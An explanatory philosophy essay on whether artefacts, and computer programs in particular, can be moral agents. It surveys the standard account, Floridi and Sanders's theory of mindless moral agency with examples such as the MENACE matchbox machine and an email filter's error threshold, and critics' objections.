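# Three ways of counting artefacts as moral: weaker conditions for agency, effects on people, and assigned value

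## The standard account of moral agency and three ways to extend morality to artefacts

An artefact is a thing that people have made for some purpose, such as a speed bump or a computer system. Artefacts can harm people, as when a computer's signal turns off a life-support machine, or help them, as when a smoke alarm saves a family. People readily describe such outcomes in moral terms, but when they ask who did right or wrong, they usually turn to the humans involved, such as the designer, the installer or the user. In recent decades, a number of philosophers have argued that this is incomplete and have proposed ways of counting the artefact itself as moral.

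Traditional ethics, as Kroes and Verbeek (2014) describe it in their *Introduction* to *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, assesses only agents and their actions. On this view, someone who makes or fires a gun may act badly, but calling the gun itself bad is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy. Calling guns morally neutral, as people often do, is the same mistake, because "neutral" is also a moral verdict on the gun. The recent dispute is over whether an artefact can literally be good or bad, or act well or badly. Quarrels about technology are much older. Kroes and Verbeek retell a Chinese story in which an old gardener refuses to use a lever for drawing water because whoever works with machines develops a machine heart. He objects to what machines do to a person's spirit, without judging the lever itself to be bad.

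### What "moral status" can mean

A moral agent is something that can do right or wrong. A moral patient is something that others can wrong or benefit, so that they owe it consideration. An adult human is normally both, and a newborn is only a patient. Many philosophers use "moral status" for patients alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines it as mattering morally for one's own sake. *Moral Status*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, ties this to having interests. On this view, paintings and cars lack moral status because nothing goes well or badly for them. We should not smash a neighbour's car, but we owe this to the neighbour rather than to the car.

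Philosophers disagree about how far moral agents and moral patients overlap. Kant reserved equal respect for moral agents, those who can apply impartial moral principles to their decisions. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), a text on the National Humanities Center's site, Tom Regan gives the same right to respectful treatment to patients who lack the capacities for agency, including many animals. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) notes that the two groups could be entirely separate, overlap in part, or coincide, or either could contain the other. Most writers seem to assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out an agent that is not a patient. A machine would be the natural candidate.

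Something can also be open to moral assessment without being an agent or a patient. We can call a famine bad without accusing it of wrongdoing. Semler separates judgements about states of affairs from judgements about acts: a world of a million happy people is better than a world of a million unhappy ones, but only the act of bringing about the worse world could be wrong. An artefact might therefore be assessed morally for its part in making things better or worse, without implying that it acted. The philosopher Deborah Johnson uses the term "moral entity" for something that belongs in moral assessment without being a moral agent.

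Claims about agency also involve responsibility, a word with several senses. Being responsible for an act ordinarily means being open to praise or blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from having the general capacity to be a responsible agent, from the virtue of a responsible child, and from having a responsibility, such as a duty to do something. An engineer can have responsibility for a bridge and yet be blameless when it falls. When people call a storm responsible for damage, they mean only that it caused the damage. The traditional conditions for blame go back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he required that the act originate in the agent, without outside compulsion, and that the agent be aware of what he or she is doing.

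### Two versions of the standard account

On the standard account, a moral agent needs mental states, free choice and an understanding of right and wrong. Himma's version, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts with agency in general. An agent performs acts, and acts involve intentions. People and dogs are agents, but a tree is not, since it grows leaves without performing any act. A *moral* agent is also accountable, because moral standards govern its behaviour and others may judge it by them. Himma says most philosophers consider the capacities to choose freely and to understand right and wrong necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency.

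One condition is the capacity to choose freely. At least, the agent must be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does in his rage. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, summarises the condition as also requiring the agent to be rational and able to deliberate.

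The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into several abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp at least basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without justification. It must recognise the facts that make a rule relevant, such as that somebody is pointing a loaded gun at another person's head. And it must apply the rule correctly in plain cases, for example by recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

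Neither capacity explicitly requires consciousness, but Himma thinks both presuppose it. He argues that it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can feel something like pride or shame. This argument may fall short, because a thing that cannot feel shame might still do wrong, even if scolding it is pointless. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, rejects the consciousness requirement but keeps other demanding conditions.

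Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), sets out a version that concerns single actions. She takes from contemporary action theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes behaviour an action, five conditions that behaviour must meet before moral evaluation is appropriate:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
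2. There is an outward, embodied event: the agent moves his or her body in some way.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, someone or something that can suffer harm or receive help.

Johnson's account depends mainly on the intending to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires. Both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and see a gun within reach. John picks up the gun and fires, and Jack does not. Their beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference. John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and Johnson holds that this step involves freedom. She concedes that such freedom is somewhat mysterious, but argues that morality and accountability make no sense without it.

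The two versions set different conditions. Johnson's list does not require the agent to know right from wrong. It does require an effect on a patient, so read literally it excludes a shot that misses and frightens nobody, though most people would judge the attempt severely. Accounts of moral agency also differ in strictness. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Kantian version, on which agents must be able to rise above their passions and act for the sake of the moral law, and a milder one, on which altruistic impulses are enough.

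### A cat, a small child, a company and a chess program

Coeckelbergh notes that on the standard account a cat can be an agent, while a plant cannot. Under Himma's conditions, however, a cat that kills a songbird is not a moral agent, and few people would disagree. The cat is presumably conscious, but it does not deliberate on reasons (Himma says the same of dogs) and has no concept of wrongdoing.

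Johnson's conditions make it harder to exclude the cat. The cat wants the bird, pounces and kills it, and the bird is a patient if any small animal is. Whether the cat counts as a moral agent then depends on whether it freely forms an intending to act. Johnson describes an old Cartesian doctrine that animals, like machines, behave from necessity, and anyone who accepts it can exclude the cat. Someone who thinks that cats intend things much as people do would have to treat the killing as an action fit for moral evaluation, because none of Johnson's other conditions excuses an animal that cannot tell right from wrong. Himma has a separate condition for that.

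The versions of the standard account give different results for a three-year-old who shoves another child off a swing. The shove looks intended, it has an effect, and the effect falls on a patient, so it seems to satisfy all five of Johnson's conditions. The three-year-old fails Himma's conditions, or perhaps partly meets them. Children acquire the abilities he lists gradually, one rule and one situation at a time, and his conditions do not specify how much is enough. Semler holds that toddlers act but are not moral agents, since they lack moral concepts.

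Older children raise a different difficulty because, Semler argues, they can act wrongly without being responsible for it. When adults tell each other that Suzie was wrong to punch her classmate, they are not teaching Suzie anything, so one cannot explain the remark away as moral education. A defender of the standard account might answer that the adults mean only that the punch would have been wrong from a grown-up. Semler finds this reading implausible, and it does seem strained. If she is right, the standard account conflates doing wrong with being open to blame for it.

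A company that dumps waste in a river is a harder case still. The public blames the company as well as its managers, and the company has procedures for weighing reasons and changing its plans. But it has no consciousness of its own, and because it has no body, it meets Johnson's second condition only through its employees. Semler points out that many theories of group agency nevertheless treat companies as moral agents. Defenders of the consciousness requirement can reply that a company contains conscious members, but then consciousness would no longer have to belong to the agent itself, and someone could then ask why the consciousness of a machine's designers and users should not count as well. Defenders could instead treat talk of a guilty company as shorthand for talk of guilty people.

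The chess program is clearly not a moral agent on the standard account. It selects one move from many, but it has no notion that any move is morally better than another, and there is no good evidence that it is conscious. Johnson accepts that computer systems in general meet conditions two to five with little difficulty. Their internal states cause the pixels on a screen to change, and such changes can help or harm people. But in Johnson's view they fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and even if we called their internal states mental, they would have no intending to act that arises from freedom.

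Some writers reply that certain programs learn and behave in ways their programmers cannot predict, and so are free in some sense. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether a computer's departures from determinism resemble human freedom in the way that matters morally. That seems a fair answer to the claim that such programs are free. It is weaker support for her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents by themselves, because if nobody can know, nobody can rule out the resemblance either.

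Coeckelbergh uses this ignorance to argue against the standard account as a whole. Philosophers have not proved even that other people are conscious, as Himma admits, so basing moral agency on inner states seems to require proof that no one can supply. Coeckelbergh infers that a "mass murder" robot would remain outside the moral sphere even if it had a mind, because nobody could show that it had one. This inference goes too far, because Himma and Johnson describe what moral agency consists in, and a thing may have a property that observers cannot verify. People also hold one another responsible on evidence well short of proof. The practical difficulty remains, though, because the assumption that other humans have minds is supported by shared biology and a shared way of life, which we don't have with machines.

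### Coeckelbergh's three alternatives

Coeckelbergh distinguishes three ways of extending morality to artefacts. Luciano Floridi and J. Sanders weaken the conditions for moral agency. They require interaction, autonomy and adaptability but not a mind, so some computer systems qualify. Peter-Paul Verbeek, drawing on Bruno Latour and others, calls artefacts moral because of their effects on people, as when a speed bump slows a driver. Lorenzo Magnani calls them moral because of the value people give them.

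The three approaches answer different questions. Floridi and Sanders make a claim about agency. Verbeek's "morality of artefacts" could mean that things act morally, or only that their effects belong in moral assessment. Magnani starts from the value people give to an artefact. A reader could accept that people give moral value to things and still keep all of Himma's conditions for being a moral agent. This three-way division also leaves out some options. Kroes and Verbeek mention the idea that artefacts embody values through the purposes for which people make them, and Coeckelbergh makes a proposal based on whether a machine *appears* to be a moral agent.

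He wants another route because he thinks all three give up the intuition that humans are somehow special with regard to morality. He calls this a "folk" intuition and says little about its content, adding "whatever that means". He objects more specifically to Verbeek that speaking of the morality of things dilutes the human-centred meaning people like to give the word. The objection is understandable, because if "moral" applies to both a judge and a speed bump, it no longer distinguishes those who can answer for what they have done.

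There are several reasons not to share this worry, at least in this form. The standard account does not require a moral agent to be human. Himma's conditions exclude some humans, such as infants, and would admit an extraterrestrial that could choose freely and understood right from wrong. The special place of humans would then rest on capacities that most adults happen to have and that other beings might one day share. Moral concern has also widened before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* opens with the question of whether anything distinctive about humanity justifies giving moral status to humans alone, and notes that many who think so want to justify practices that make animals suffer. Because the intuition that humans are special has been used in this way, it needs an argument to support it.

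The three alternatives probably also differ in how much they conflict with the intuition. On Coeckelbergh's reading, Magnani still treats people as the source of an artefact's value. Someone who follows Verbeek in taking the effects of artefacts seriously could still blame only humans. Floridi and Sanders conflict with the intuition most, because they extend moral agency itself to things without minds.

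## Moral agents without minds: the account of Floridi and Sanders

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". They want to avoid the question of whether machines have minds, and look instead at how a machine behaves, how its behaviour changes, and whether that behaviour can lead to good or evil.

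Floridi and Sanders are responding partly to an imbalance in ethics. Environmental ethicists have spent decades enlarging the class of moral patients to include animals and much of the natural world, but few philosophers have tried to enlarge the class of moral agents. Business ethicists have admitted companies, but on the understanding that a company reduces to the people in it. Software does not fit this scheme well. Traditional moral reasoning also distinguishes moral evil, which humans produce (war and torture, for example), from natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) had already suggested that harm from autonomous software, which runs without supervision, does not fit neatly into either category.

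### Levels of abstraction

People disagree about what an agent is. Floridi and Sanders think attempts to define the term fail because people don't say which features of a thing they are considering. In 1950, Alan Turing avoided a similar dispute over whether machines can think. He first limited what the judge could observe to a conversation through a computer interface, then set out what a machine must do to count as intelligent.

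Floridi and Sanders give the example of an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector who may buy it, says that it has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original and that the body has been repainted recently. Carole, an economist, says that the old engine consumed too much and that spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, but it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane. All three speakers may be right about it, though they describe mostly different features.

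An *observable* is a variable that can hold only a declared kind of data, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. For example, "number of previous owners" is an observable whose possible values are whole numbers. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Anne's level might contain security, storage and ownership history, and Carole's might contain running costs, market value and maintenance costs. If a fourth person, Delia, considers everything that Anne and Ben consider, her level includes both of theirs, and Floridi and Sanders call it lower, meaning more concrete or detailed. In a companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders acknowledge a debt to computer science, where engineers manage complex systems by building them in levels and then need to make sure that the whole works correctly.

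Some descriptions are still better than others even when their levels are stated. People can rank levels by how informative and coherent they are and how well they fit the data, and they can directly compare two analyses that use the same level.

The method also treats whatever it describes as a *transition system*, a set of states and the transitions between them. The car's state at a given moment is the list of values its observables have then, such as in the garage, engine off, anti-theft device on. A transition from one state to another is external if it takes an input from the surroundings or gives an output to them, and internal otherwise.

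Whether a change of state counts as an internal transition or a response to input depends on the level of abstraction. To someone who can see the speedometer but not the accelerator pedal or the fuel gauge, speeding up to 60 miles per hour is an internal transition, because no outside cause is visible. If the observer can also see the pedal, the same event is a response to input. Hidden variables can also make a system look non-deterministic, because the observer sees the same state lead to different successors and cannot see why.

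### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

At a very high level of abstraction, an agent is any system that brings about a change in its environment. A human being satisfies this, but so does an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders therefore add detail until earthquakes drop out, and arrive at three criteria, each relative to a chosen level:

1. *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act upon each other, so that the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
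2. *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without a stimulus. It performs internal transitions, for which it needs at least two states.
3. *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state, so that an observer may view it as learning from experience how to operate.

Suppose a system in state *s* receives an input *i* and moves to a new state *s*′ according to a rule *R*, so that *s*′ = *R*(*s*, *i*). An interactive system changes state in this way. An autonomous system can also change state without an input. In an adaptive system, past inputs can replace *R* with a different rule, *R*′.

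These requirements are modest. Floridi and Sanders count the gravitational pull between two bodies as interaction. A warning light that flashes on a timer would be autonomous in their sense, as long as the observer cannot see the timer. Adaptability is the most demanding of the three, but it does not require the agent to be aware of having learnt anything.

Floridi and Sanders apply the criteria to several examples. A rock filmed for 30 seconds does not interact with its environment, but over a much longer period it does, because erosion becomes visible. A hospital thermostat that reads the patients' condition and the room temperature and controls the heater is interactive, but neither autonomous nor adaptive. A futuristic thermostat that could also change state by itself and regulate its own criteria for heating the ward would be an agent. A company is also an agent, because it deals with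 its employees and other organisations, makes internal changes and adapts its strategies.

### MENACE, the machine made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders explain the difference between changing state and changing the rule with a machine that Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built from matchboxes and beads. He wrote about it in 1961 and called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. It plays noughts and moves first. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move.

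To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position, and its colour decides where the nought goes. The game ends after at most five of these moves, and the operator then adjusts the boxes used. If MENACE lost, the bead taken from each box stays out. If the game was a draw, the operator puts two beads of that colour back in each box, and if MENACE won, four.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box for the empty board holds 12 beads, four for each of the three distinct opening moves, allowing for symmetry (centre, corner and edge). The chance of opening in the centre is 4 in 12, or 33%. If MENACE opens there and loses, the chance falls to 3 in 11, or 27%. A draw would raise it to 5 in 13, or 38%, and a win to 7 in 15, or 47%. Over many games the beads for losing moves run out, and MENACE stops losing.

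Whether this machine is an agent depends on how much of it the observer can see:

| Level of abstraction | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board after each move, and the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | A long series of games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full mechanism | The games, the boxes with their beads, and the operator's manual | Yes | Yes | No |

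MENACE is interactive at every level because it takes the opponent's cross as input and produces a nought as output. Floridi and Sanders also count it as autonomous at every level, since the position on the board does not determine its next move. Only its adaptability depends on the level. Someone who watches a single game cannot tell whether the machine would play differently after a hundred more, but a tournament observer can use ordinary statistics to show that the chance of a given move in a given position changes with experience. As far as the tournament observer can tell, its rule for choosing moves evolves, so MENACE meets all three criteria.

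An observer who can see inside the boxes sees that MENACE always moves by taking a random bead from the correct box and always learns by following the manual. Only the number of beads changes, and the beads are now part of the visible state. The tournament observer sees *R* give way to *R*′, but the observer of the full mechanism sees one *R* throughout, acting on a larger *s*. To this observer, MENACE is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

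This is hard to reconcile with another remark by Floridi and Sanders, that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if a system stores its transition rules in its visible internal state. MENACE with its boxes open seems to be such a system, because the beads determine how it will play. One could describe the beads as a rule that changes or as data to which an unchanging rule applies. Both descriptions use the same observables, so fixing the level of abstraction does not settle, in this case, whether the rule changes.

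Floridi and Sanders choose the level for real software according to what users can see. Anyone could read the code of early programs, but the users of most commercial software cannot inspect its code, so something like the tournament level is appropriate for them. Oddly, this means that a company could turn an agent into a non-agent by publishing its program's code, without changing anything the program does. Designers and users may also disagree about the same program, and *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* bases its criticism of the account on this difference.

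A defender could answer that people are in the same position. If scientists could one day observe every state of a human brain and the fixed rules that update it, a person would stop being adaptive at that level too. Floridi and Sanders take no position on whether science could ever model a person like this. The answer would keep the account consistent, but whether something is an agent would then depend on what the observer can observe as well as on the thing itself.

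Floridi and Sanders hold that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level of abstraction. The class of agents is still wide. It includes SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to fracture a structure. SmartPaint is an agent if the observer can see the vibrations and the electrical changes but not how the paint works.

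### The hospital case

An agent of this sort might do nothing but play noughts and crosses. Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as one that can perform a *morally qualifiable* action, and they count an action as morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. This leaves open whether to judge a particular act by its results or by the intentions and principles behind it. It also leaves open what good and evil are, which Floridi addresses in a separate theory about the worth of information objects.

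They then ask the reader to watch two figures, H and W, through a security camera in a hospital. Both respond to a patient's presence, for instance by recording facts about her health. Both can change state on their own, as when they combine past and new information and decide to change the room temperature. Both revise their procedures based on which treatments have succeeded. Suppose that H kills the patient and W cures her. Each could have acted differently, and each changed its behaviour several times as new information came in. One is a human being and the other an artificial agent. Floridi and Sanders conclude that anyone who cannot tell which is which should agree that both are moral agents.

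The case works much like Turing's test, and it depends heavily on the choice of observables. These leave out everything that would distinguish a person from a program, from a pulse to a bad conscience, so H and W look alike. Very different things can look alike when few enough of their features are observed, so the argument also needs the claim that the chosen observables include everything that matters for moral agency. Floridi and Sanders accept this. They treat each objection as a proposal to add an observable and try to show that the addition is unnecessary.

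If they succeed, the cases that were difficult for the standard account become simple. The company that dumps waste in a river is a moral agent. So is the three-year-old who shoves another child off a swing, and so is the cat that kills a songbird, provided that the bird's death is an evil. Floridi and Sanders say that animals can be moral agents without displaying free will, emotions or mental states. The chess program qualifies only if it learns from its games and its moves can do somebody good or harm. Most people would resist calling the cat a moral agent, and to accept the account they would have to separate the claim that the cat is a source of evil from the claim that it deserves reproach.

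### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that a machine has no goals by saying that they could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables. Many artificial agents display it, and H and W could both display it, so adding it would not help the reader tell them apart. They leave it out because a description without goals helps them analyse cases in which groups and institutions do good or harm collectively. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a typology of AI systems, comes closer to requiring goals. It keeps the three criteria but adds normativity as a fourth, after comparing them with an account of minimal agency that includes goal-directed behaviour.

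A more serious objection is that a moral agent must mean something by its action, want to perform it and know that it is doing so. This is close to Johnson's requirement of an intending to act. Floridi and Sanders answer that nobody can count on having access to such states in another being. An observer would need a God's-eye view or some infallible inner intuition, whereas an analysis limited to stated observables needs neither. In their view, moral agency depends on whether an agent plays the "moral game". Whether it means to play, or knows that it is playing, becomes relevant only later, when people ask whether it deserves praise or blame.

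They add that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would regard human beings as moral agents even when describing them as zombies, without feelings, knowledge or intentions, because people would still raise and lower welfare.

Neither reply is conclusive. The point about access resembles Coeckelbergh's argument from ignorance and has the same weakness, because something can be a condition for agency even if it is hard to check. A consequentialist can call an earthquake's results terrible but still needs a reason not to call the earthquake an agent. Floridi and Sanders have such a reason in their three criteria, but their reply then depends entirely on those criteria, and whether they are enough is the point in dispute.

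Floridi and Sanders discuss freedom without entering the debate over determinism. They argue that artificial agents are already free in the sense that they are non-deterministic systems, which they consider uncontroversial and also true of humans. In their view, such agents also pass the usual practical test, because they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. They could have chosen differently because they have information about their situation and meet all three criteria.

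For MENACE, being free in the non-deterministic sense means that a different bead might have come out of the box, which few people would call a choice. Randomness makes the machine's conduct harder to predict but gives it no control over that conduct. A system may also look non-deterministic only because the chosen level of abstraction hides what determines it, and its freedom would then reflect nothing more than the observer's ignorance. The practical test is more promising, but it assumes that the machine chooses at all, which someone like Johnson denies.

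### Accountability without responsibility

The only objection Floridi and Sanders find strong is that nobody can hold an artificial agent responsible. They concede that praising or blaming such an agent would be ridiculous.

Floridi and Sanders distinguish two reasons for not holding an agent responsible. Holding it responsible may be unfair, because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, or it may make no sense, because the agent is not the kind of thing that one can blame. The objection concerns the second reason. It amounts to saying that a moral agent must be something that people could, in principle, put on trial. Floridi and Sanders reject this as a juridical fallacy, because it reduces all moral assessment to deciding who deserves praise or blame. They think people also need to identify where good and evil come from, and can do so before assigning praise or blame, or without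 assigning either.

They call this *accountability*. An agent is accountable for something if it is the source of that thing and the thing is morally qualifiable. To be responsible, the agent must also have the right intentional states, so an agent can be accountable without being responsible. In ordinary English, accountable people must answer for what they have done, and Himma uses the word in much the same way. An agent that is accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense need not be able to answer for anything.

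They support the distinction with three examples. Search-and-rescue dogs often help save lives. Their owners and the people they find may be deeply grateful, but for the dogs it is a game, and nobody can hold them morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders still identify the dog as the source of a good action and a main player in a moral situation. Good parents evaluate the conduct of children too young to be responsible for it, and people expect them to. This resembles Semler's argument about Suzie, whose punch was wrong even though she could not yet be blamed for it.

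The last example is Oedipus, who did his best to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both without knowing it. He is not responsible for the evil, yet he is its only source, and Floridi and Sanders call this tension the definition of the tragic. They read his self-blinding as a symbolic response to a condition he could not escape.

The examples show that an agent can be the source of good or evil without deserving praise or blame, but they give less support to the claim that the agent can be mindless. Oedipus deliberates, intends and suffers, and lacks only some crucial knowledge. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that the child will become responsible in time, so they add the dog. But the dog presumably sees, wants and enjoys things. To make the case for an agent with no inner life at all, Floridi and Sanders have to return to H and W.

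Floridi and Sanders also say that people who re-engineer a harmful artificial agent are not punishing it, just as people who build higher banks are not punishing the river. That seems right, but the comparison weakens their case, because nobody thinks a river is a moral agent. The difference must lie in the artificial agent's autonomy and adaptability, and a critic can ask why the capacity to change its own rules should turn a source of harm into a source of *moral* evil.

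### A threshold for good and evil

Even if blame is out of place, people still need a way to say whether an artificial agent behaves well. Floridi and Sanders propose a *threshold function*. At a given level of abstraction, the function *f* takes the values of all the observables, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a *tolerance*, *τ*. The agent is morally good at that level if *f*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) never exceeds *τ*, and morally evil if some action takes it above *τ*. People use the function to evaluate a moral agent's conduct, not to decide whether something is a moral agent, so an agent that exceeds its tolerance is still a moral agent.

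Their main example is a program that filters unwanted email and learns its user's preferences. In 2001 they would have called the filter's action bad if it wrongly blocked or admitted even one message. For a program that goes on learning, they now think it more realistic to allow some percentage of errors, so *f* can be the number of wrongly sorted messages divided by the number of incoming messages.

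In an invented example with a tolerance of 2%, a filter that makes 17 errors in 1,000 messages has a value of 1.7% and is morally good. If it makes 26 errors in the next 1,000, the value for that batch is 2.6%, and the filter is morally evil. Floridi and Sanders use "evil" to mean only that the filter has exceeded the agreed tolerance, though the word is startling for a program that misplaced nine more messages than before.

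The verdict also depends on how the messages are grouped, so whoever sets the tolerance also has to choose the period over which errors are counted. The two batches together contain 43 errors in 2,000 messages, or 2.15%. With a tolerance of 2.5%, the filter would pass on the combined figure but fail on the later batch alone. With a tolerance of 2% and a running count from the first message onwards, a single error among the first 49 messages would make the filter evil.

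Counting errors leaves out their effects on people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 17 errors were 15 advertisements that got through and two wanted messages that were lost, one of them a hospital's summons to an operation, while the 26 errors were all advertisements. Most users would much prefer the filter with 26 errors. If the function counts each lost message as ten advertisements, the scores become 35 and 26, which reverses the ranking. But the number ten comes from a judgement about what matters to people, not from the observables. The count also leaves out who is affected. A filter that loses two messages from different senders scores the same as one that loses two from the same sender.

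Floridi and Sanders would probably accept much of this. They say that people set the tolerance using ethical judgement, and that thresholds for human conduct are only partly quantifiable and usually rest on some form of consensus. For the futuristic thermostat, they suggest measuring the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, treated as points in a space with several dimensions. For organisations, they list expectations such as equal opportunity, honesty and good service, but do not attempt a formula.

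Floridi and Sanders find a moral threshold for MENACE too, though they admit it takes "a little contrivance". In their example, a company sells a game that uses a similar machine as the player's opponent. The program would behave unethically if it still lost after a reasonable learning period, because people could beat it too easily and the game might fail on the market. "Unethical" here means little more than "defective". A threshold function can record whether a program stays within agreed limits, but it can't make those limits moral.

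### Modification, isolation and deletion

Human communities respond to members who break accepted rules with disapproval, with isolation and, at the extreme, with death. Floridi and Sanders propose a parallel series for artificial agents:

- monitoring and modification, or in plainer terms maintenance
- removal to a disconnected part of the network
- deletion without a backup

Floridi and Sanders point out that antivirus software already works similarly, since it offers to report, repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. They also suggest that societies may eventually need agencies to police artificial agents, much as societies came to need courts and prisons for people.

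Floridi and Sanders do not think artificial agents need new rules. They go through the 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, to see how much of it a program could follow. The only one of its 16 guidelines they doubt a program could follow is the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and they add that it may not be reasonable to expect this of a human software engineer either.

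The sanctions apply to the agent directly, without a search for its creator. Floridi and Sanders think such a search often fails because teams write software, managers shape it, ready-made components of uncertain origin go into it, and programs interact in ways nobody foresaw. They give the same reply to a fifth objection, that enlarging the class of moral agents brings no real advantage. They say that once people accept that an evil may have a non-human source, they will feel less pressure to hold some human responsible no matter what.

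An engineer would repair, disconnect or delete a harmful program whether or not she considered it a moral agent, and antivirus programs quarantine files that nobody blames. Calling the program a moral agent mainly changes what people say about the harm afterwards. That is useful if no human was at fault, but it could give an excuse to a manager who cut the testing short. Floridi and Sanders do insist, however, that the creators of artificial agents have responsibilities of their own.

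### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, later applied the idea of mindless agency to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He reports asking one for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and getting a foolish answer, though he notes that such errors tend to disappear soon after people discover them. He thinks that comparing these models to parrots undersells them, because they rework the text they were trained on into new text. In his view, they show that people have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand.

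Floridi was still defending this position in 2025, when he argued in Public Seminar that John Searle's criticism of artificial intelligence stands. Searle, an American philosopher, argued that a machine can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Floridi compares people who find understanding in AI to people who see faces in clouds, and calls this a new form of animism.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of one of Floridi's books, reports his view that "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer and that "artificial agency", also the title of a forthcoming book of his, would be more accurate. Its example is a dishwasher, which cleans plates as well as a person does but by an entirely different process. It can do this because engineers have enclosed it in a space that suits it. Floridi calls this "enveloping", and thinks that people are adapting much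 of the world to AI in the same way.

The basic idea has not changed. In a reply to one of the contributors, Floridi cites the 2004 paper alongside his later work for the claim that AI is a new form of agency. But the emphasis has moved. In 2004 the main question was whether a program could be a source of good and evil in its own right. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces a lecture by Floridi, presents the separation of agency from intelligence as important for design, governance and regulation. Enveloping also explains why agents without minds can succeed, whereas the three criteria only identify them.

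The larger change is that Floridi now takes a position on whether artificial agents have mental states, a question he and Sanders set aside in 2004. He says that present systems understand nothing. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier method, since they objected to arguments that rely on access to an agent's inner states. Denying that a language model understands is also a claim about its inner states, and by their 2004 standards it needs a stated level of abstraction and observable evidence. The question about Laura's mother provided such evidence, but it no longer supports the claim once models answer questions like it correctly. If Floridi instead agrees with Searle that no behaviour, however good, would amount to understanding, he is relying on something that observables alone cannot show. His argument for accountability needs neither claim, because he and Sanders designed it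 to hold whether or not the machine has a mind.

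## Objections to moral agency without minds

Critics of Floridi and Sanders attack different steps of their argument, so it helps to write the steps out:

1. Anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at some level of abstraction is an agent at that level.
2. An agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent.
3. Some artificial systems are agents, and can cause good or evil, at a level of abstraction suited to moral judgement.

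If all three are true, some artificial systems are moral agents. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* states that moral agency depends on the level of abstraction, and an observer who may pick any level can count some very unlikely things as agents. The words "suited to moral judgement" are therefore important, because the argument works only if some levels are better than others for moral purposes.

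### Agency that disappears when someone reads the code

MENACE stops being an agent when somebody opens the matchboxes, although this changes only what the observer knows. The word "agent" then seems to work like "surprising". A card trick surprises people who don't know how it works, but nobody thinks the surprise is a property of the cards. If agency is like this, it seems a poor basis for moral judgement.

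Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, base an argument on the difference between what users and designers see. They treat an artificial agent as a program that follows a table, roughly a list of situations and what the program does in each. They distinguish unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables. An email filter with an unmodifiable table might always block the same 50 words. With a modifiable table, it might add words when its user marks a message as junk. With a fully modifiable table, it could also rewrite the instructions that govern how it learns.

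A filter's designer can tell which table it has, though a user may not be able to. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that the designer's view reveals a difference between a program with an unmodifiable table and a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They then consider a program with a fully modifiable table that meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. They grant it "learning\*" and "intentionality\*", with asterisks that apparently mark senses different from the human ones, but argue that its designer still has strong moral responsibility.

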